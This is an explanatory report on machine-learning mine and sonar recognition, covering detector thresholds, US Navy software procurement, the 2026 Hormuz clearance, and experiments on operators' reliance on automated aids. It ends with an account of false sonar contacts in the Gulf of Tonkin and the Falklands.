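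It is unclear why Test B was so much harder, because the seabed, distance, angle and vehicle's path all varied together. The software that coloured the images, which used five combinations of colours and brightness settings, may also have contributed. Each network was trained only once, and DETR had far less training than its designers gave it, so the study can't show which design is best.

The same three dummies appeared in both development and testing, which should have made the tests easier. The study doesn't show how well the detectors would perform on a mine of a different shape. Powarzyński and colleagues consider the detectors suitable for ranking contacts for a human analyst, but not for making the final classification.

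### Why the seabed produces false alarms

A rock about the size of a mine has a highlight and a shadow, just like a mine. Sand ripples produce rows of highlights and shadows, because the slope facing the sonar reflects sound and the trough behind it stays dark. A small mine can disappear in this pattern. Fish also reflect sound well, and a school swimming above the seabed can cast a shadow.

In early 2023, the U.S. Navy admitted in a request for research proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, that its own software had this problem. Engineers had designed the software for uniform seabeds with little marine life, and in shallow coastal waters it could not tell targets from the clutter that marine life causes. The Navy gave no figures, but it said it would consider an improvement significant if it brought performance in complex waters close to what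 the Navy already required in simple ones.

The Navy also wanted the software to learn from operators' decisions in the field without forgetting what it had learned before. SensorMAX's engineers face the same problem of forgetting. When a bidder asked about future changes of sensor, the Navy replied that it did not expect the algorithm to work on datasets it had not trained on. That is realistic, but it means someone has to collect and label images before the Navy can rely on the software in a new place or with a new sonar.

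### Choosing a model for each seabed

One solution is to train a separate model for each environment. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, Captain Jon Haase, who managed the Navy's underwater drone programme, said this would require "a fleet of models" and a registry to track which to use where. He called this an ongoing challenge.

To choose the right model, the crew must know what the seabed is like before surveying it, and a single survey line may cross sand, rock and weed. The vehicle could classify the seabed as it goes and switch models automatically, but if it misclassified the seabed, it would search for mines with the wrong model. Running every model and accepting any alarm would miss fewer mines but raise more false alarms. If five models each had a false alarm rate of 1% and their errors were independent, together they would flag almost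 5% of harmless objects as mines.

Past scores may not help a navy choose a detector either. Of the five Polish detectors, Faster R-CNN had the best development scores but performed worst on Test A. A better method would be to lay a few dummy mines in the new area and see which detector finds them, though this takes time and so few mines give only a rough estimate.

### What the US Navy bought from Domino

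Since 2022, the US Navy has used Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) to retrain its sonar models quickly and keep track of them. The project uses software from the San Francisco company Domino Data Lab and four other firms. Separate contractor teams use Domino's platform to train, test and release the models that recognise mines.

Domino's latest contract, dated 22 April 2026, is worth $16.6 million for the first year, according to the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026). The total would reach $99.7 million only if the Navy took up all four one-year options, which would run until April 2031. The notice describes software for systems throughout the department and mentions neither mines nor the Strait of Hormuz.

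That connection comes from a Reuters report of 1 May, which Military Times published as *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026). Iran had laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz during its war with the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Reuters that if underwater drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to move to the strait, the Navy could have them ready for Iranian mines "in a week rather than a year". His example was hypothetical, and the Navy had no immediate comment. Retraining in a week would also require enough images of the Iranian mines.

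The software combines data from several sensors, including side-scan sonar and cameras. It lets the Navy monitor how well each model performs in the field, identify failures and send out corrected versions. Before AMMO, the Navy could not do this at scale once a model was in use, according to Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*. The company says that retraining used to take 12 months and putting a new model on the vehicles another six, and that each now takes six days. During an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected new sensor data, trained models on a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to operators.

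Neither the Navy nor Domino has explained publicly what makes the system treat a model as faulty. A sudden rise in alarms per square kilometre would be one sign, and sailors' corrections another. False alarms are easy to find this way because somebody looks at each one, but when the model misses a mine, there is no mark for anyone to check. If 100,000 images that the model left unmarked contain ten missed mines, and an analyst examines 1,000 of the images at random, the chance of seeing none of the ten is about 90%. Surveying the area again with a different sonar, or laying dummy mines in it, would reveal more than such a check.

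Before the war, in a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit said the technology had halved the time it takes to search the seabed for mines. Missions were two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors, though sailors still reviewed the images. Campbell gave no hit rate or false alarm rate, so these figures measure speed and labour but do not show whether the faster searches missed more mines.

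### The clearance of Hormuz

*U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said on 27 August 2026 that American forces had cleared the recognised shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz. The work had taken about four and a half months. *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026) points out that the claim covers the transit routes, not the whole strait. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later dismissed the claim and demanded proof, according to Republic World's *Strait of Hormuz Cleared of Iranian Sea Mines, Commercial Ships Sail Freely*.

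Divers and underwater drones cleared the mines, but official accounts don't seem to report how many the recognition software found or missed, or whether models managed through Domino were in use. The length of the operation is little evidence for or against the software, since nobody has published how long the same work would have taken without it.

A cleared lane can also be mined again. On 28 November, American forces destroyed an Iranian drone boat that they said was trying to lay more mines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines*.

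### What a miss costs and where to set the threshold

A mine-hunting detector should report even objects that are very unlikely to be mines, because a missed mine can sink a ship and kill its crew, while a false alarm only takes time to check. If checking an object costs $10,000 and a mine left in place has a one in ten chance of doing $100 million of damage to a tanker, leaving a mine costs $10 million on average. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the object is a mine exceeds 10,000 ÷ 10 million, or 0.1%.

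An engineer can't simply set the software's confidence threshold to 0.1%, because the scores are rarely calibrated well enough. On Test B, every YOLOX report had a confidence of at least 30%, but fewer than 1% of the reports were correct.

Time is the other limit. The next table gives illustrative results at different thresholds for one detector with a d′ of 3, in an area with 10 mines and 1,000 harmless objects, assuming each alarm takes two hours to check.

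| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Mines missed | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 25% | 0.1 | 250 | 520 |
| 95% | 8.8% | 0.5 | 88 | 195 |
| 80% | 1.5% | 2 | 15 | 47 |
| 60% | 0.3% | 4 | 3 | 18 |

Halving the time in a table like this is easy if missed mines are not counted. Each day a strait stays closed also costs money, which gives a commander a reason to accept a higher threshold.

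Using a different threshold at each step helps. At ten seconds per image, an analyst could review all of YOLOX's reports on Test B in about 48 hours. Sending a vehicle back to each one for two hours would take almost four years, or about one year if merging the overlapping patches removed three-quarters of the reports. It therefore makes sense to show sailors many doubtful contacts and send vehicles only to those that still look suspicious. The Defense Innovation Unit was strictest at the last step, where it required a vehicle to reject 95% of seabed clutter and a person to approve the attack.

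For detecting and classifying mines on the seabed, the unit preferred a classification rate of at least 60% and a false alarm rate of at most 40%. It did not define the false alarm rate. If it means the share of harmless objects reported as mines, a detector that just met both targets would have a d′ of about 0.5, and in the example above it would miss 4 mines and raise 400 false alarms. If it means the share of alarms that are false, the standard is much stricter. *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy announced three winners in the autumn and said they had shown they could locate, identify and destroy mines, but the article gives no scores.

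Repeated passes can make up for a low hit rate. If each look finds 60% of mines, three independent looks would find about 94%. Looks from different directions are closer to independent, because a cylindrical mine that is hard to recognise end-on may be obvious from the side. But a mine buried in mud is hard to see from any direction.

The hit rate also determines how many mines probably remain after a search. If a search that finds 95% of mines turns up nine, it has most likely missed one or none. At the 57% hit rate YOLOX achieved on Test B, finding nine would mean that about seven more probably remain. Central Command does not appear to have published such an estimate for Hormuz.

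## Experiments on operators who work with automated aids

Published hit rates for mine-recognition software usually describe the software alone. In most systems, however, an operator decides what to do about each mark the software makes, so the result at sea depends on which marks the operator believes. Operators over-rely on an aid when they accept its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its right advice. To avoid both errors, they must tell good advice from bad, often by looking at the same image that the software analysed.

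### Students searching for mines

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 students at Dalhousie University in Canada search sonar images of the seabed for mines. For each image, the students either clicked on a mine or chose "no mine". Half of the images contained a mine, which the researchers had inserted with a realistic shadow and noise. The students searched two sets of 50 images alone and two sets of 100 images with an aid that drew a rectangle around each suspected mine.

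The aid had a different threshold in each of its two sets. At both thresholds it was right on 83 of the 100 images, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.

| Aid's threshold | Mines marked | False alarms on images without a mine | Share of marks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 87% |
| Low | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 79% |

Without the aid, the students were right on 70% of the images in their first set and 84% in their second, probably because they had practised in between. With the aid, they were right on 81% at the high threshold and 82% at the low one. Their sensitivity and their confidence in their own ability were both significantly lower with the low-threshold aid than in the second unaided set. The high-threshold aid made no significant difference to either.

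The aid could have improved the students' accuracy. A student who is right on 84% of images without the aid has a d′ of about 2, the same as the aid. The best strategy is to demand less evidence inside a rectangle and more everywhere else. If the student's mistakes and the aid's were independent, this strategy would raise accuracy to about 90% at either threshold. Knocton and colleagues suggest that students who had become less confident may have relied on the low-threshold aid instead of examining the images properly. This is a guess, because the article does not give the number of false marks the students accepted.

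### What changes when people know the false alarm rate

Before each aided set, the experimenters told half of the students whether the aid would raise many false alarms but miss fewer mines, or raise few false alarms but miss more. The other students had to work this out for themselves.

The warning changed how ready the students were to report a mine. Knocton and colleagues measured this with a score of −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where zero means no bias and a higher score means more reluctance to report a mine. Among students who had not heard the false alarm rate, the score fell from 1.12 with the high-threshold aid to 1.01 with the low-threshold one. They reported mines more readily because the aid did, although mines were no more common. Among the informed students, the score fell only from 1.12 to 1.09.

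The informed students were closer to the ideal. When an aid raises more false alarms, each mark is weaker evidence of a mine, but an unmarked image is stronger evidence that there is none. In this experiment, the two effects would almost cancel out for someone who weighed both correctly. Every group scored above 1, which means they were all reluctant to report mines, although at sea a missed mine is usually far worse than a false alarm.

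Informed students also trusted the aid more, perhaps because its false alarms no longer surprised them. But they were no better at separating mines from harmless objects, and no more confident. The aid's average error rate doesn't show which of its marks are wrong.

The warning was also misleading. The script gave the false alarm rate as 24% or 12% of trials, but those were shares of the images without a mine. As shares of all images, the rates were 12% and 6%. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future experiments should tell people what share of the alarms is real, which is closer to what an operator looking at a mark needs to know.

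### Trained operators over 24 hours awake

Students lack a sonar operator's training, so they may overlook errors that a professional would notice at once. For *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test at the US Naval Health Research Center with 36 service members who had trained to find threats on the seabed.

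The participants scrolled through sonar surveys from practice missions, into which the researchers had inserted ten artificial targets. Five were of the type that the participant had orders to find, and only those counted toward the hit rate. The aid drew a dashed circle around each suspected target of that type. The participant accepted or rejected the circle, outlined the object, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A survey could take up to three hours.

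Each participant went a day and a night without sleep or caffeine and searched four surveys in that time, at 7 in the morning, 6 in the evening, soon after midnight and 7 the next morning. Each did one of the two daytime surveys without the aid and the other three surveys with it.

In the daytime, participants found 79.4% of the targets with the aid and 78.7% without it, and their sensitivity was about the same either way. Surveys took an average of 103 minutes with the aid and 89 without it, though the evidence for a real difference in time was weak. With 36 people and five targets per survey, the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of several percentage points in the hit rate, but a large benefit is unlikely.

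In the daytime, participants accepted about 27% of the false circles they saw and rejected about 22% of the correct ones. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 for telling correct circles from false ones. In the earlier example of 10 mines and 1,000 harmless objects, a detector with a 95% hit rate marked 9.5 mines and 88 harmless objects on average. Operators who judged those marks as Smith's participants did would keep about 7.4 of the mines and 24 of the harmless objects. They would remove almost three-quarters of the false alarms but also dismiss about two mines that the software had found.

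Something similar probably happened in the experiment. Smith and colleagues withhold the aid's hit rate, but they say it marked a high proportion of the targets, and they counted a target as missed if the participant rejected the circle marking it. So most of the missed targets were probably ones that the aid had marked and the participant had rejected.

Smith and colleagues calculated their published false alarm rates of around 80% in an unusual way. They counted a correct rejection only when someone properly identified one of the other target types or rejected a false circle. They left out all the rocks and debris that participants rightly passed over without comment, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an operator would mistake a harmless object for a target.

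### Accuracy and confidence after a night without sleep

By the last survey, participants rated their sleepiness at about 8 on a nine-point scale, up from 4 at the start. The table shows how their results with the aid changed.

| Measure | Daytime | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False circles accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct circles rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
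| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes per survey | 103 | 84 | 73 |

The hit rate held steady, and Smith and colleagues found no convincing change in over-reliance or under-reliance. The fourth row is the chance that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct report than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence ratings did not help separate correct reports from wrong ones, and 1 would mean that they separated them perfectly. The decline to 0.70 came from false alarms, for which average confidence rose from 2.1 to 2.5, while confidence in real targets stayed near 3.6.

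The change is modest but matters because commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object. A tired operator who is surer of a false alarm could lead a commander to send a vehicle to a rock before a real mine. The hit rate alone would not reveal this.

Nobody in the experiment searched a survey while tired and unaided, so the results can't show that the aid kept tired operators from missing more targets. Smith and colleagues had access to the operators only during a short training period and could not bring them back for a second night. In an earlier study by the same group, operators kept up their performance through a similar night without any aid. Smith and colleagues therefore attribute the steady hit rate to skill and practice.

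Practice also complicates the other results. The late surveys were each participant's third and fourth, so people may have worked faster because they had learned the task or wanted to leave. Trust may have fallen because participants had seen many more false circles by then, whether or not they were tired. An experiment could separate these causes by having some rested operators search the same number of surveys and some tired operators search without the aid.

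### Software that classifies contacts for a submarine crew

Mine hunters can examine a sonar image for as long as they like, but a submarine's track managers have to follow many moving contacts at once. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia (UWA) have studied track management with funding from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The group provided A$79,974 in 2015 for research on using automation to protect track managers from fatigue, according to UWA's *Human-Machine Performance in Submarine Track Management*. It provided a further A$82,087 for research on operators' trust in automatic motion analysis, according to UWA's *Automated track motion analysis to aid the submarine Track Manager*.

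In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), Monica Tatasciore and her colleagues compared two kinds of automated help. Participants monitored the positions and headings of contacts in a simulator. They had to classify each contact, mark its closest point of approach (where it would pass nearest to the submarine) and dive when necessary. One group did everything by hand. Software recommended actions to a second group and carried them out for a third. Late in the task, the software recommended or entered a wrong classification.

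Both kinds of automation reduced workload. Recommendations improved performance on the tasks they covered, but participants who received them did worse than the manual group on the tasks they still had to do alone. One likely reason is that reading and checking advice takes attention away from other work.

Automatic action had no such drawback. The automation performed its tasks perfectly until it failed, and participants did as well as the manual group on everything else. Their situation awareness (an operator's knowledge of what is present, what it means and what will happen next) was no worse than the manual group's, and neither was their performance when they had to return to manual work.

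When the software misclassified a contact, participants whose software acted by itself were less likely to notice than those who received recommendations. Immediately after the error, they also classified contacts less accurately than the manual group did. An operator can evidently have a good picture of where the contacts are without checking how the software classified them. A captain who relied on such a system might see an efficient, well-informed crew for weeks and learn only after a mistake that nobody had been checking the classifications.

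### How automation affects the return to manual work

The submarine result is unusual because situation awareness did not decline. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, summarise a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which combined the results of earlier experiments. As software took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and the ability to resume manual work declined. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Griffiths and colleagues note that some other experiments have not found it either.

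Their own experiment used simulated air traffic control, which, like track management, requires people to predict whether moving objects will come too close to each other. For 102 of the 204 participants, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left the participant to judge whether they would conflict. For the others, it automatically changed an aircraft's altitude to prevent the conflict. In both groups, the software failed to deal with 6 of 30 conflicts, and the participant had to intervene.

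Participants who had only the highlighting responded faster to the conflicts the software missed. This is plausible because they had been judging pairs of aircraft all along. The highlighting also marked pairs that would pass safely, so participants could not just accept every mark.

Griffiths and colleagues also paused the simulation every three minutes to ask participants how they felt. With either kind of software, participants resolved fewer of the conflicts that the software missed after their workload or fatigue had risen. This is a problem for navies because crews have more reason to hand work to software when they are busy and tired, which is also when they are less likely to catch its failures.

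High trust was a poor warning sign of worse performance. In this experiment, people resolved more of the conflicts the automation missed when their trust was above their own average. In an earlier experiment by Griffiths's group, rising trust led to slower responses. Reducing a submarine's automation whenever an operator reported high trust might therefore worsen performance.

### Showing operators how the aid reached its advice

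A rectangle or class label alone gives the operator no reason to accept or reject it. One proposed remedy is transparency, showing what information the aid used and how it reached its recommendation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. Overall, transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people responded to proposals or supervised automation. The results varied with the task and the display, and none of the experiments used sonar.

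The University of Western Australia has tested transparency in automated aids with a simulated task in which people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. They compare travel time, fuel consumption and likelihood of discovery, allow for hazards such as thunderstorms, and weight each factor by its importance. An aid recommends one vehicle. If a storm will delay a vehicle by 14 minutes but the aid adds only 10, its recommendation may be wrong. A simple display shows only the aid's final scores, while a fuller one also shows the 10 minutes, which the participant can compare with the 14 on the map.

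In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues assigned 193 people to one of these two displays and to an aid that gave correct advice on either 65% or 90% of trials. Participants accepted good advice 94% of the time with the fuller display and 88% with the simpler one. With the fuller display, they also took 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision instead of 18, and reported a slightly lower workload.

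The fuller display helped most with the less reliable aid. People with the simpler display handled good advice less accurately when it came from that aid than when it came from the reliable one, and the fuller display removed the difference. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because an acceptance counted as correct only if the participant also judged whether the aid's information was accurate, which is easier when the aid shows its calculations.

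Transparency did not prevent over-reliance. With the fuller display, participants rejected 76% of the bad recommendations from the less reliable aid, but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. With the simpler display, they rejected 67% of the more reliable aid's bad recommendations, so they accepted about a third of them with either display. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants stopped checking an aid that was usually right, but they did not track what participants looked at.

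Checking a reliable aid less often may be reasonable. The more reliable aid could give bad recommendations on at most 10% of trials, so if participants accepted 35% of those, over-reliance led to bad decisions on no more than 3.5% of trials. The less reliable aid could give bad recommendations on up to 35% of trials, and accepting 24% of those would lead to bad decisions on up to 8.4%. The more reliable aid can therefore lead to fewer bad decisions in total, even though people catch a smaller share of its errors. On a submarine, however, a single uncaught error may matter more than the total.

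### Letting people ask for an explanation

If people ignore explanations they haven't asked for, they might pay more attention to those they request. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), using the same kind of task with 73 students and then 88 others. The aid recommended the right vehicle on 80% of trials. Participants sometimes had a simple display, sometimes had a full one, and sometimes could choose between them.

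The students chose the full display on only about 41% of missions, although it took no extra time to appear. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions that looked difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never chose it. Having the choice did not make decisions more accurate than a fixed display did, and in the first experiment students reported a higher workload when they could choose.

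In the first experiment, the full display also made students more inclined to agree with the aid, but no better at telling good recommendations from bad. They accepted 92% of the good recommendations with the full display and 88% with the simple one. When 80% of the advice is right, agreeing more often produces more correct decisions, so an explanation can appear to help without protecting against the bad advice it is supposed to expose.

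Tatasciore and colleagues also pooled their group's studies of this task and found that, overall, the fuller display made people's use of the aid more accurate and faster, reduced workload and increased trust. The two new experiments therefore suggest that the benefit depends on details of the setup. In the first, the researchers mixed full and simple displays in the same block of trials and let students study the mission before the advice appeared, which may have weakened the effect.

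These results are hard to transfer to sonar because the vehicle aid calculates a short sum, and the screen shows everything needed to check it. A neural network that classifies ship noise may have more than 100,000 weights, and listing them would not explain how it classified a sound. Its designers could highlight the tones that contributed most to the score, and an operator could look for them on the frequency display. But this would show only that the tones were present, not that they came from a submarine. Tyagi's method of matching a contact with stored recordings may be easier to check because an analyst can compare the recordings directly.

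Better displays might also help operators, even without giving advice. In a thesis at the University of Southampton, Fay (2023) redesigned submarine control room displays, including one that merged sonar with target motion analysis, and found benefits over contemporary designs. A merged display could show operators a track and the sound it is based on in one place, which should make a tracker's mistakes easier to notice.

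### From the laboratory to a patrol

Targets were far more common in these experiments than they are at sea. Half of Knocton's images contained a mine, so at least 79% of the aid's marks were on mines. If the same aid searched the area with 10 mines and 1,000 harmless objects, it would mark about 8 mines and 120 harmless objects at its high threshold, and 9 mines and 240 harmless objects at its low one. Only about 6% of its marks would be on mines at the high threshold, and 4% at the low one. People tend to ignore alarms that are usually false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Knocton's students had little chance to show this effect because most of the marks they saw were correct.

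Smith's surveys were more realistic, but each contained ten targets, whereas operators at sea often search a whole survey without finding one. Other research on visual search suggests that people give up sooner when targets are rare. The experiments therefore probably understate how often an operator on patrol would miss a mine, with or without an aid.

The software in these experiments also failed often. In the air traffic experiment, it missed a conflict about every 15 minutes. A tracker on patrol might work for days between serious errors, and if people check reliable aids less, over-reliance could be worse on patrol than in any of these experiments. This is difficult to test because participants are likely to become more watchful after the first failure they notice, so an experiment on unexpected failures gets only one good observation from each person.

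Crews also have some advantages over most of the participants, who were students who had learned the task that day and worked alone. A professional knows what a trawler sounds like and how the aid has behaved in the past, and on a submarine a supervisor checks the operator's work. But training does not seem to be enough to make an aid useful. Smith's trained operators, like Knocton's students, did about as well without the aid as with it.

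Sonar aids may still be useful under other conditions. In both experiments, people could find most of the targets alone and had time to examine every image. An aid could help more when there is too much data for anyone to look at all of it, or when it is much more sensitive than the operator. A navy could measure this by inserting artificial targets into real surveys during routine work and giving the aid to only some of its operators. It would learn how professionals respond to rare targets over months instead of hours.

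Even that test would not reproduce the fear of combat. None of the participants in these experiments believed that a missed contact could kill them, unlike the crews in the Gulf of Tonkin and the Falklands who reported torpedoes and submarines that were not there.

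## False sonar contacts in the Gulf of Tonkin and the Falklands

On the night of 4 August 1964, the crew of the destroyer USS Maddox reported at least 26 torpedoes in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam, almost certainly all of them false contacts. In 1982, British ships and helicopters near the Falkland Islands attacked one suspected submarine after another, although Argentina never had more than one submarine on patrol there. Neither navy used machine learning, but the conditions that misled their crews could also mislead a trained classifier.

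### Why the crew expected torpedoes

The first attack, on 2 August, was real. Three North Vietnamese boats fired torpedoes at Maddox, which was gathering intelligence off the coast, and missed. President Lyndon Johnson then ordered a second destroyer, USS Turner Joy, to join Maddox on patrol, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008).

Early in the evening of 4 August, an American listening post warned the ships that North Vietnam was planning an operation against them that night. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history written for the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), Hanyok concluded that the listeners had misread an order. The North Vietnamese had ordered three boats to prepare for "military operations" but had named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase can also mean a long journey. They were in fact salvaging two boats damaged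 on 2 August. Captain John Herrick, who commanded both destroyers from Maddox, did not know that the warning was only an interpretation.

The night was moonless and stormy. Maddox's captain, Herbert Ogier, described the action three weeks later in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Maddox Report of Tonkin Gulf Action of 4 August 1964* (1964). His radar operators tracked several fast contacts and lost them. At 9:34 pm they found another, 9,800 yards away and closing at 35 to 40 knots. Turner Joy opened fire five minutes later. At 9:42 pm, Maddox lost the contact after it appeared to turn sharply away, as the boats had done on 2 August after launching torpedoes. At the same time, the ship's sonar picked up a noise.

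### From one noise to 26 torpedoes

Accounts differ on who called the noise a torpedo. Ogier reported that the sonar room detected it and the crew classified it as a torpedo. According to Hanyok, the sonar operator reported only a spike of noise, and officers in the combat information centre, which combines the ship's sensor reports, decided it was a torpedo because the radar contact had just turned.

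If Hanyok is right, the officers used the radar contact to interpret the noise, and the noise then seemed to confirm the radar contact, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. The supposed launch was also implausible because the contact had turned when it was more than 6,000 yards from the destroyers, while North Vietnamese instructions called for launching within 1,000 yards.

Maddox turned hard to avoid a reported torpedo, and the sonar room almost immediately reported another. A sharply turned rudder reflects the noise of the ship's own propellers, which resembles the sound of a torpedo's fast propeller. Each report led to another turn, which could produce another report. The sonar team had trained for submarine hunts at 15 to 20 knots and had little experience of how the ship sounded while weaving at 30.

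High speed also made real sounds harder to detect. If it raised the noise level by 20 dB, the sonar could detect a given sound at only a tenth of the range, assuming the sound spread evenly in all directions. The sonar therefore produced the most reports of other vessels at high speed, when it was least able to detect them.

Ogier wrote that he did not think it appropriate to question the reports during the action. This is understandable, because an unnecessary turn does little harm and a torpedo can sink a destroyer. He later judged only the first three reports valid. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Gulf of Tonkin Incident (Part 2)* gives a lower total of 22 reports and describes an evaluation that accepted only one torpedo.

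Turner Joy's sonar never detected a torpedo, but the same type of sonar had missed torpedoes that passed close by in exercises, so the lack of a detection is weaker evidence that there were none than it seems. After Maddox warned of a torpedo, four of Turner Joy's crew thought they saw a wake about 300 feet away. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Turner Joy Action Report for Gulf of Tonkin 4 Aug 1964*, her crew described taking evasive action after two later warnings without seeing a wake.

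The destroyers' gunfire may have misled the radar operators in much the same way. According to Time's *Shots in the Dark*, shells threw up columns of water that appeared on the screens as new contacts.

### What each commander knew

The commanders followed the action through messages and telephone calls. The times below come mainly from the LBJ Library's *Transcript of Telephone Conversations 4-5 August*, the U.S. Naval Institute's account and the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 4 August 1964*. The ships' clocks were 11 hours ahead of Washington's, and staff officers argued about the difference for part of the afternoon.

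| Washington | Ships | What people knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 9:12 am | 8:12 pm | Defence secretary Robert McNamara tells Johnson that unidentified vessels are appearing and disappearing on Maddox's radar |
| 10:04 am | 9:04 pm | The Pentagon tells Pacific Command that the ships are under attack |
| 12:22 pm | 11:22 pm | Admiral Ulysses Sharp, head of Pacific Command, reports about ten torpedoes |
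| 1:27 pm | 12:27 am | Herrick's message doubting many of the contacts and torpedoes arrives |
| 1:59 pm | 12:59 am | Sharp reads Herrick's doubts to General David Burchinal at the Pentagon |
| 2:48 pm | 1:48 am | Herrick reports that the original ambush was genuine but the rest is confusing |
| 4:08 pm | 3:08 am | Sharp tells McNamara there is a "slight possibility" that no attack took place |
| 5:23 pm | 4:23 am | Sharp cites an intercepted message as the best evidence yet, and Burchinal says McNamara is satisfied |
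| 6:07 pm | 5:07 am | Sharp says he will order the air strikes |
| 11:36 pm | 10:36 am | Johnson announces the retaliation on television |

Officials in Washington were discussing retaliation before the ships opened fire. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation* (1964) records McNamara telling the secretary of state at 9:55 am that he wanted to do more than attack the boats. The 10:04 report of an attack also came about 35 minutes before Turner Joy opened fire.

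The number of torpedoes reported should have been a warning. A North Vietnamese P-4 boat carried two torpedoes, so 26 would have required 13 boats. At 12:22 pm, Sharp noted that three boats could not have fired so many, but he concluded that there must be more boats rather than that some of the torpedoes were imaginary.

Herrick wrote in his message that "freak weather effects on radar and overeager sonarmen may have accounted for many reports". He noted that nobody aboard Maddox had seen the enemy, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. In a later message he was less cautious about the start of the action, but he still named his own ship's propeller noise as a possible source of some torpedo reports.

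Sharp also understood the problem. At 2:08 pm, he told Burchinal that when sonar operators are keyed up, "everything they hear on the Sonar is a torpedo". Burchinal asked whether he was still sure there had been a torpedo attack, and Sharp said he had no doubt, even though he discounted most of the individual reports that were supposed to prove it.

Johnson had approved a strike by early afternoon, according to Hanyok, though he still wanted confirmation of the attack. Shortly before 5 pm, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff settled on five pieces of evidence: a searchlight, lights seen on a boat, two statements from an intercepted message, and Sharp's judgement. None came directly from the sonar, but false torpedo reports had helped prolong the action and shape the account on which Sharp based his judgement.

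The intercepted message seemed to describe the battle from the North Vietnamese side. Hanyok found that the NSA had combined two unrelated messages in one translation and left almost 90% of the relevant intercepts out of its later reports. Officials found the intercept more persuasive than the sonar evidence, so better sonar might not have prevented the retaliation. On 7 August, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which allowed Johnson to expand the war in Vietnam.

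### How long the errors lasted

Ogier's report still counted three torpedoes as valid and credited Turner Joy with sinking two boats. Some of those judgements rested on contacts that had disappeared, but a radar reflection from a wave would also disappear. In the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tonkin Gulf Incidents of 2-4 Aug 1964*, a member of Turner Joy's crew stated that a contact stayed on his screen for about 15 seconds after firing stopped, then vanished, and that he judged it sunk.

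Pilots overhead saw no boats. James Stockdale, who searched for more than 90 minutes, later wrote that the destroyers were shooting at phantom targets. Herrick's own investigation found that the sonar had picked up Maddox's movements rather than torpedoes, according to War History Online's *Deep Water, Dark Secrets*.

The strongest evidence that no attack took place came from North Vietnamese radio traffic, which the NSA kept secret for four decades. Hanyok used it to show what the boats were doing that night. A reply to him, the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), found his case convincing. The US Navy's museum now calls the reports false in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Gulf of Tonkin Incidents August 2-4, 1964*. Some veterans disagree, and an article reposted by Vietnam Veterans for Factual History defends the original account and quotes Herrick's statement that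 the ambush was genuine. But eyewitness reports of lights and wakes on a dark, stormy night are weaker evidence than the boats' own radio traffic.

### British attacks on suspected submarines

The British faced a real submarine, which made false contacts harder to dismiss. Argentina invaded the Falklands on 2 April 1982, and Britain sent a naval task force to retake them. Argentina had four submarines, but two were unfit for a war patrol. On 25 April, British helicopters caught a third, the Santa Fe, on the surface off South Georgia and damaged it so badly that its crew abandoned it. The helicopter crews had found it by radar and by eye, not by sonar. Only the San Luis, a small German-built diesel-electric submarine, remained on patrol near the Falklands.

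Published totals for the anti-submarine weapons the British used, including torpedoes, depth charges and mortar bombs, range from about 150 to more than 200. The totals may differ partly because the Limbo mortar on some frigates fired three bombs at a time, which could count as one attack or three weapons. Almost none of the targets were submarines, though a few weapons may have exploded near the San Luis.

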